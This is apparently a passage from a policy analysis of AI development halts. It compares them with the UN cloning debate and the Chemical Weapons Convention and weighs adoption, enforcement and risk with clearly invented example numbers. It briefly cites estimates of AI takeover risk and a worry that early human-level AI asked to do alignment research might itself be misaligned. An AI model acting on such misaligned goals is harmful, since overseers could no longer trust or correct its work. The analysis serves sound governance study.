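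The biggest difference between a nuclear test ban and an AI halt is that instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometers away, but a training run sends out no such signal. Satellites can find a large data center but can't show what it is computing. Negotiators of an AI halt would therefore start with the kind of verification problem that nuclear negotiators put off in 1963.

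### Human cloning at the United Nations

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against reproductive cloning (creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person). They wanted to deal later with research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo and destroy it to get its stem cells. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* reports that the two governments did not think a ban on both could succeed.

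Conditions strongly favored a narrow ban on reproductive cloning. UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* reports widespread agreement on the need for one, and no country had a reproductive cloning industry to protect. But a group of countries including Costa Rica and the United States wanted to ban cloning for research as well. Costa Rica submitted its own draft treaty in 2003, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

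This group regarded research cloning as the deliberate destruction of human life, so banning only reproductive cloning seemed to them like approval of research cloning. They also thought the narrow ban would be hard to enforce, because once laboratories had cloned embryos, a doctor could secretly implant one, and no government could ethically intervene in the pregnancy.

Neither side gave way, and in November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question. On March 8, 2005, the General Assembly adopted a declaration against all forms of human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, as Arsanjani (2017) recounts in *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*. The declaration is not binding, and only 44% of the UN's 191 members voted for it. Germany and France had started the process, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it, according to C-Fam's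 *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms*.

Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't help much here, because military secrets were not at stake. The theory of depth explains why Britain, which allowed research cloning, opposed the full ban, but not why the narrow ban failed, since the narrow ban would have required almost nothing of any country. It failed because some governments preferred no treaty to one that covered half of what they wanted.

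The same thing could happen with AI if people who want to stop all frontier development come to see a ban on superintelligence as permission for everything else. They could also repeat the argument that a narrow ban is hard to enforce, because automated AI research, much like the cloned embryo, would be legal and would bring a violator most of the way to the banned product. Sanders and Casar took a risk similar to Costa Rica's when they put a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI in one bill.

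So far, supporters of a broad AI halt seem more willing to compromise than opponents of research cloning were. The Future of Life Institute has at different times backed a pause on training, a ban on superintelligence and ordinary safety standards. Few of its allies think a narrow ban would be immoral in itself, as many of those opponents did.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, lists human cloning, along with chemical and biological weapons, as an encouraging example of a red line. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, so the example is reasonable, but this restraint didn't come from a global treaty. Many countries passed their own laws, the procedure would be dangerous for mother and child, and a cloned baby would bring its country no military advantage and little profit. Governments and companies expect enormous advantages from superintelligence, so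 national laws alone would probably be much less effective against it.

### Chemical weapons and the problem of definition

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, had to ban chemical weapons without banning the chemical industry. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma of arms control, because almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but armies have used it to kill people.

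The Chemical Weapons Convention defines weapons by their purpose. It counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore keep a tank of chlorine, but the same tank would be a chemical weapon if its owner planned to gas a village with it. The definition also covers munitions designed to release toxic chemicals and equipment designed specifically for use with those munitions.

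A separate annex contains three lists of chemicals. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Fundamental Provisions*, negotiators chose the chemicals for their toxicity, their history as weapons and their commercial uses. Inspectors use the lists to decide which factories to check, but they can also visit some that make unlisted chemicals. The text on the Parliament of Canada's website says the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical intended as a weapon counts as one even if it is on no list, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

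This arrangement mattered in 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent. Novichok agents were not on the lists, but the treaty already prohibited using one as a weapon. If it had banned only the listed chemicals, it would not have covered the attack. Member countries added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

A treaty on superintelligence could likewise forbid anyone to develop it by any method and use a compute threshold only to decide whom to inspect. A project below the threshold would still be illegal if its aim was superintelligence, so the ban would still apply as training became more efficient. In MIRI's draft, by contrast, crossing the threshold without permission is itself the violation.

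*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends the convention as a model because it works even where harmful and legitimate activities look alike. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) also recommends regulating AI by intended use and foreseeable effects. It opposes rules based on training compute, arguing that they could burden harmless systems and miss real weapons. The convention suggests that governments can define the offense by purpose and still use measurable thresholds to direct inspectors.

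However, purpose is a much better test for misuse than for loss of control. Chlorine does not become a weapon by accident, but people who fear superintelligence expect it to be dangerous even if its developers mean well. A company could, for example, truthfully say it was training a model to cure cancer. Inspectors at a chemical plant can also check whether the quantities fit the stated purpose, and a hundred tons of nerve agent is clearly too much for testing gas masks. They would find no such obvious mismatch with a general-purpose model, because almost any legitimate project could use a more capable one. A treaty could forbid superintelligence regardless of purpose, but then a court would again have to decide which systems qualify.

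The convention's success is also weaker evidence about deep treaties than its membership suggests. Most members never had chemical weapons, so they gave up little. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990, before the convention existed, to destroy most of theirs. Downs and colleagues would probably call it shallow for nearly every member. It was deep for Syria, which joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and later used chemical weapons again.

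Inspections were a more serious concern because they could expose trade and military secrets. The negotiators let any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory, but they also let the host cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what the inspectors could see. These protections made the inspections acceptable but may have made them less useful, since no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Software that could prove what a chip had computed without revealing the model would offer AI companies similar protection, though governments would first have to trust the software.

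## Which halt removes the most risk once its chances are counted?

A broad halt removes more risk than a narrow one if everybody obeys it, but it removes none if no government adopts it. One simple way to compare halts is to multiply three numbers:

expected share of risk removed = *A* × *E* × *R*.

Here *A* is the chance that governments adopt the halt, *E* is the chance that enforcement then holds, and *R* is the share of the risk that the halt removes if enforcement holds. Enforcement holds only if inspectors catch serious cheating and governments keep the halt in force.

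Multiplying *E* by *R* gives a halt's effectiveness, or how much risk it removes on average once governments have adopted it. A broad halt is a better aim than a narrow one when

*A*(broad) / *A*(narrow) > [*E*(narrow) × *R*(narrow)] / [*E*(broad) × *R*(broad)].

For instance, if the broad halt would remove four times as much risk as the narrow one, it is the better aim as long as governments are more than a quarter as likely to adopt it.

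### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula works and are not forecasts. Suppose a ban on superintelligence has a 20% chance of adoption, because it requires little of anyone today. If adopted, it has only a 30% chance of being enforced successfully, because inspectors have trouble recognizing a forbidden project. If enforcement succeeds, the ban removes half the risk. The expected share of risk removed is 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 3.0%.

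A halt on all frontier development might have only a 4% chance of adoption. If it were adopted, enforcement would have a 70% chance of holding, because the rule is easier to check. If enforcement held, the halt would remove 90% of the risk. The expected share of risk removed is therefore 0.04 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 2.5%.

The ban comes out slightly ahead. However, its effectiveness is 0.15 and the full halt's is 0.63, so the full halt needs only 24% of the ban's chance of adoption to match it. The full halt comes out ahead if its chance is above about 4.8%, and nobody can predict politics well enough to tell a 4% chance from a 5% chance.

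The table adds the other two halts. The compute cap has a lower chance of adoption than the ban because a low cap would stop the leading companies' next models, but inspectors can help check compliance by counting chips. The capability-triggered pause restricts little at first, but companies can dispute the tests and continue research below the threshold.

| Halt | Adoption | Enforcement holds | Risk removed if it holds | Expected share removed | Adoption needed to match the ban |
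|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3.0% | – |
| Compute cap | 8% | 60% | 60% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| Capability-triggered pause | 15% | 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 18.8% |
| Halt on all frontier development | 4% | 70% | 90% | 2.5% | 4.8% |

### Which input matters most?

The formula multiplies its inputs, so raising any one of them by a tenth raises the result by a tenth. The input that matters most is therefore the one that could be wrong by the largest factor. An estimate of 4% could easily be several times too low or too high, while an estimate of 90% can't be much too low. The next table varies one input at a time over ranges that are also invented.

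| Input varied | Ban on superintelligence | Halt on all frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 5–40% gives 0.8–6.0% | 1–10% gives 0.6–6.3% |
| Enforcement holds | 10–60% gives 1.0–6.0% | 50–80% gives 1.8–2.9% |
| Risk removed if it holds | 20–80% gives 1.2–4.8% | 80–100% gives 2.2–2.8% |

Nearly all the uncertainty about the full halt is over whether it would be adopted. For the ban, enforcement and the danger from systems just below superintelligence matter almost as much as adoption. If the ban removed only 20% of the risk, perhaps because models that remained legal could automate AI research, the full halt would be the better goal as long as its chance of adoption was above 1.9%.

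The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, a slowdown under a US–China deal, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five *AI 2040* authors gave Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and domestic regulation without a deal 8 to 25%. Lifland, who was "very much not confident" in his precise numbers, put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 72% under Plan A, 45% with domestic regulation and 25% in an all-out race. By his numbers, Plan A would cut the risk by 47 points compared with the race and domestic regulation by 20, so Plan A is the better aim if it is more than 43% as likely as domestic regulation. It is 38% as likely at the bottom of the two ranges and 60% as likely at the top, so these estimates don't settle the question, and they don't cover an indefinite halt.

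Such estimates can also change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the five, had already revised his estimate of Plan A's chances by the time he discussed the plan on a podcast from Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

Carlsmith argues that, in deciding what to campaign for, the overall chance of success matters less than how much difference extra effort makes. In the example, each percentage point of adoption gained for the full halt removes 0.63% of the risk, compared with 0.15% for the ban. To remove as much risk, a campaign for the ban therefore has to gain more than four points for every point that the same effort would gain for the full halt. That may well be possible, since legislators who already accept half of an argument are easier to win over.

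The formula also treats adoption and enforcement as separate, although officials who expect a halt to fail are less likely to adopt it. If officials learned that the ban had only a 30% chance of holding, and this halved its chance of adoption, the ban would remove 1.5% of the risk and drop to last place.

### How a warning could change the order

A single probability of adoption averages over very different futures. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a frightening but not catastrophic AI incident. The invented figures below average out to the same 20% and 4% chances of adoption as before.

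| | Adoption of the ban | Risk the ban removes | Adoption of the full halt | Risk the full halt removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 18% | 2.7% | 2% | 1.3% |
| Incident | 28% | 4.2% | 12% | 7.6% |

On these figures, the ban on superintelligence is the better aim in calm times, and the full halt is much better after an incident. An incident might well help broad halts more than narrow ones because the AI that caused it would already exist. The ban would not have stopped that AI, so frightened voters might want a halt that would have.

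Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. In 2010 the German government extended the working lives of its nuclear plants. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the government shut the oldest plants within days, and parliament voted that summer to close them all. But France and the United States only tightened their safety rules after the same accident, so a warning doesn't reliably produce a broad halt. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident has so far led to proposals of both kinds, and Congress has passed none of them.

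Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that months of Covid lockdown and trillions of dollars in government payments looked impossible in January 2020 but soon became policy. He thinks planning in those first weeks would have been extremely valuable, even though almost everyone would have dismissed it. By the same reasoning, somebody should draft a broad AI halt well before it has a realistic chance of passing.

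MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that nobody can count on a warning incident before a calamity, and suggests that governments might pause without one.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a way for the two sides to agree in advance. They would name a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred. Both sides could accept this because people who doubt that AI is dangerous don't expect the triggers to occur, while people who fear AI do. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honor it, since he says AI developers have crossed earlier red lines with almost no hesitation.

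### What is the extra time worth?

A halt that only delays dangerous AI removes risk if somebody uses the delay to make AI safer. *R* therefore depends on what people do during the halt as well as on what the halt forbids.

Skeptics point to how little earlier researchers achieved without capable models. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a 2023 essay, argues that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. It adds that MIRI, a leader in this work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about how to make Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos safe. This history is a fair warning against stopping too early, but it is weaker evidence against a halt now, because researchers could study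 far more capable models than they had in 2020.

Carlsmith compares several ways to use the time a halt would provide. Human researchers are few and slow, so if they have to solve a hard alignment problem alone, the halt may have to be very long. AI systems could do the research much faster, but only if the halt leaves them enough computing power and allows them to experiment on other models. Soares and Yudkowsky would instead use the time to make people intelligent enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains.

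The best breadth for a halt depends on which of these plans is right. A strict halt on frontier work, with no exception for safety research, would suit Soares and Yudkowsky's plan but would block much of the automated research that Carlsmith favors. His plan requires a narrower halt, which may not have to be long.

Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level AI can be relied on to solve the alignment problem, because it might be misaligned. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so governments should prepare for a long one. They would want the halt to last until the alignment field has a several-year record of solving alignment problems and there is general agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence.

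If safe superintelligence would save lives, delaying it also means that some people will die who could have been saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that, for people alive today, this makes even a perfectly run halt worthwhile for at most a few years. His conclusion holds even if the initial risk from superintelligence is 99%, because the best length for a halt depends on how fast it reduces that risk.

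Carlsmith roughly estimates how much a year's delay must lower AI risk to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the AI risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For humanity's long-term survival, it only has to lower the risk by more than 0.1 points.

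The best length for a halt depends on the standard used. Suppose the first year lowers the AI risk by 4 points and each later year lowers it by half as much as the year before. The third year lowers the risk by 1 point and the fourth by only 0.5, so people who count only those now alive should end the halt after three years. People who care mainly about humanity's survival should continue for six, because the sixth year still lowers the risk by 0.125 points. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and thinks at least a few years of delay would be worthwhile, possibly many more.

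### Costs and failed halts

A broad halt costs more than a narrow one, and people start paying once governments adopt it, whether or not enforcement holds. Let *K* be the cost of a halt as a fraction of the harm to expect from AI without one. The expected net benefit is then

*A* × (*E* × *R* − *K*).

If *K* is 0.01 for the superintelligence ban and 0.10 for the full halt, the net benefits in the example are 2.8% and 2.1%, so the costs hardly change the comparison. But someone who thinks AI is a tenth as dangerous should make both values of *K* ten times larger. The ban's net benefit is then 1.0%, while the full halt's is −1.5%, which is worse than doing nothing. People who disagree about the danger can therefore disagree about breadth even if they accept the same estimates of politics and enforcement.

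The formula also assumes that a halt that collapses leaves the world no worse off, which may be too optimistic. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, quotes a critic who fears that if the deal broke down, the race would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the deal, because companies would have built up so much computing power. The reviewer doubts that speed is such a major cause of risk and thinks knowledge of how to align AI matters too. If a collapse made the original risk a fifth larger, the full halt in the example would remove 2.3% instead of 2.5%. The difference is small because enforcement has a good chance of holding, and it would be larger for a halt that was likely to collapse.

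Strict enforcement can create new dangers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members use cyberattacks or military strikes, as a last resort, against a country trying to build superintelligence. This threat may deter cheating, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start a war. Carlsmith worries most about halts that put a single project or country in control of AI development, and he also fears that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. He still supports serious work toward a halt but thinks its advocates should admit that some versions could do more harm than good.

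### Do early steps lead to a broader halt?

Governments could start with a modest halt and go further later. Scher and colleagues think arms control has usually developed this way. They sketch six stages, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

| Stage | Main steps | Does it halt AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips | No |
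| 2 | They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on high-consequence AI systems and announce large training runs in advance | No |
| 3 | They negotiate the training ban and research restrictions, and test ways to verify how chips are used | Not yet |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect | Yes |
| 5 | The world works on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power | Yes |
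| 6 | The world builds superintelligence safely | No, the halt ends |

The early stages would build trust and the means of verification without forbidding any training run. The plan therefore goes from no halt to a very broad one without passing through a ban on superintelligence alone. The United States and China's incident channel and their agreement to keep humans in charge of major military operations resemble parts of the first two stages. The later stages depend on the two countries declaring their chips, which they have not agreed to do.

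MIRI also suggests starting with a short pause to give governments time to prepare a stable, long-term moratorium. The United States could pause alone first and use that as leverage for a global pause, but MIRI thinks an international pause would probably be safer and easier to achieve politically.

The AI Futures Project would begin with its broadest rule, a temporary pause, and replace it once officials could carry out its more permissive plans. Similarly, in its *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China stop all new training runs while they count each other's chips, then restart research the following year under shared rules.

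The two groups propose opposite starting points, but both expect early measures to make later ones easier. The AI Futures Project argues that early restrictions set a precedent and let officials learn how to manage stricter ones, and that domestic experience would help in designing an international agreement. In August, all of its members wanted to try moderate restrictions right away, and their first choice was a rule reserving 5 to 20% of computing power for safety research.

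Under the formula, a measure that removes no risk by itself can still be valuable if it makes a halt more likely to be adopted and enforced. Suppose chip tracking raised the full halt's chance of adoption from 4% to 6%, and the chance that enforcement would hold from 70% to 80%. The expected share of risk removed would rise from 2.5% to 4.3%.

Neither group has much direct evidence that this would happen with AI. Stricter nuclear inspections did grow out of weaker ones, but the partial test ban did not lead to a comprehensive ban for 33 years.

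Building up in stages also takes time, and Scher and colleagues explain why time is short. They think large secret government AI sites probably don't exist yet but might once governments see what superintelligence would mean for their power. Chips will also spread to more places. And once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, inspectors will have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures than controlling training. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate could therefore be much harder to enforce than the same treaty would be today.

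A first step can also set its compute cap too high. Scher and colleagues favor a low cap from the start because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and guessing too high could be disastrous. Their proposed treaty's technical body could lower the cap later, unless the governing council vetoed the change, but lowering it would not undo a dangerous model already trained.

People also disagree about whether a compromise would lead to a full halt or replace it. According to Mowshowitz, *AI 2040* is sympathetic to a complete shutdown but doesn't recommend it, on the grounds that it would be unstable and hard to win support for. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the narrower Plan A would work as written, because he expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. But he sees some value in the attempt because he thinks it might produce evidence that persuades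 leaders to shut everything down.

Critics of weak first steps fear that a modest law would satisfy the public and end the pressure for anything stronger. Polls give this fear some support, since most people who prefer a ban to no regulation would rather have mandatory standards than a ban. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that its own most ambitious option, a ceiling on each company's estimated risk, could crowd out rules that are harder for companies to manipulate if officials ran it badly.

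How much this objection matters depends on how much risk the first step removes. In the worst case, passing the superintelligence ban destroys any chance of a full halt. In the example, the ban removes 15% of the risk on average once governments adopt it, while the full halt removes 63%. Even in the worst case, then, passing the ban is a mistake only if the full halt would otherwise have had more than a 24% chance of being adopted, so supporters of a full halt should accept the ban if that chance is 4%.

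They should be much warier of a law that does almost nothing. A law that removed only 2% of the risk and ended all hope of a full halt would be a mistake if the full halt had more than about a 3% chance. The ban itself could become a poor choice after a serious incident, because the full halt's chance might then briefly rise above 24%, just when legislators would be most eager to pass something quickly.
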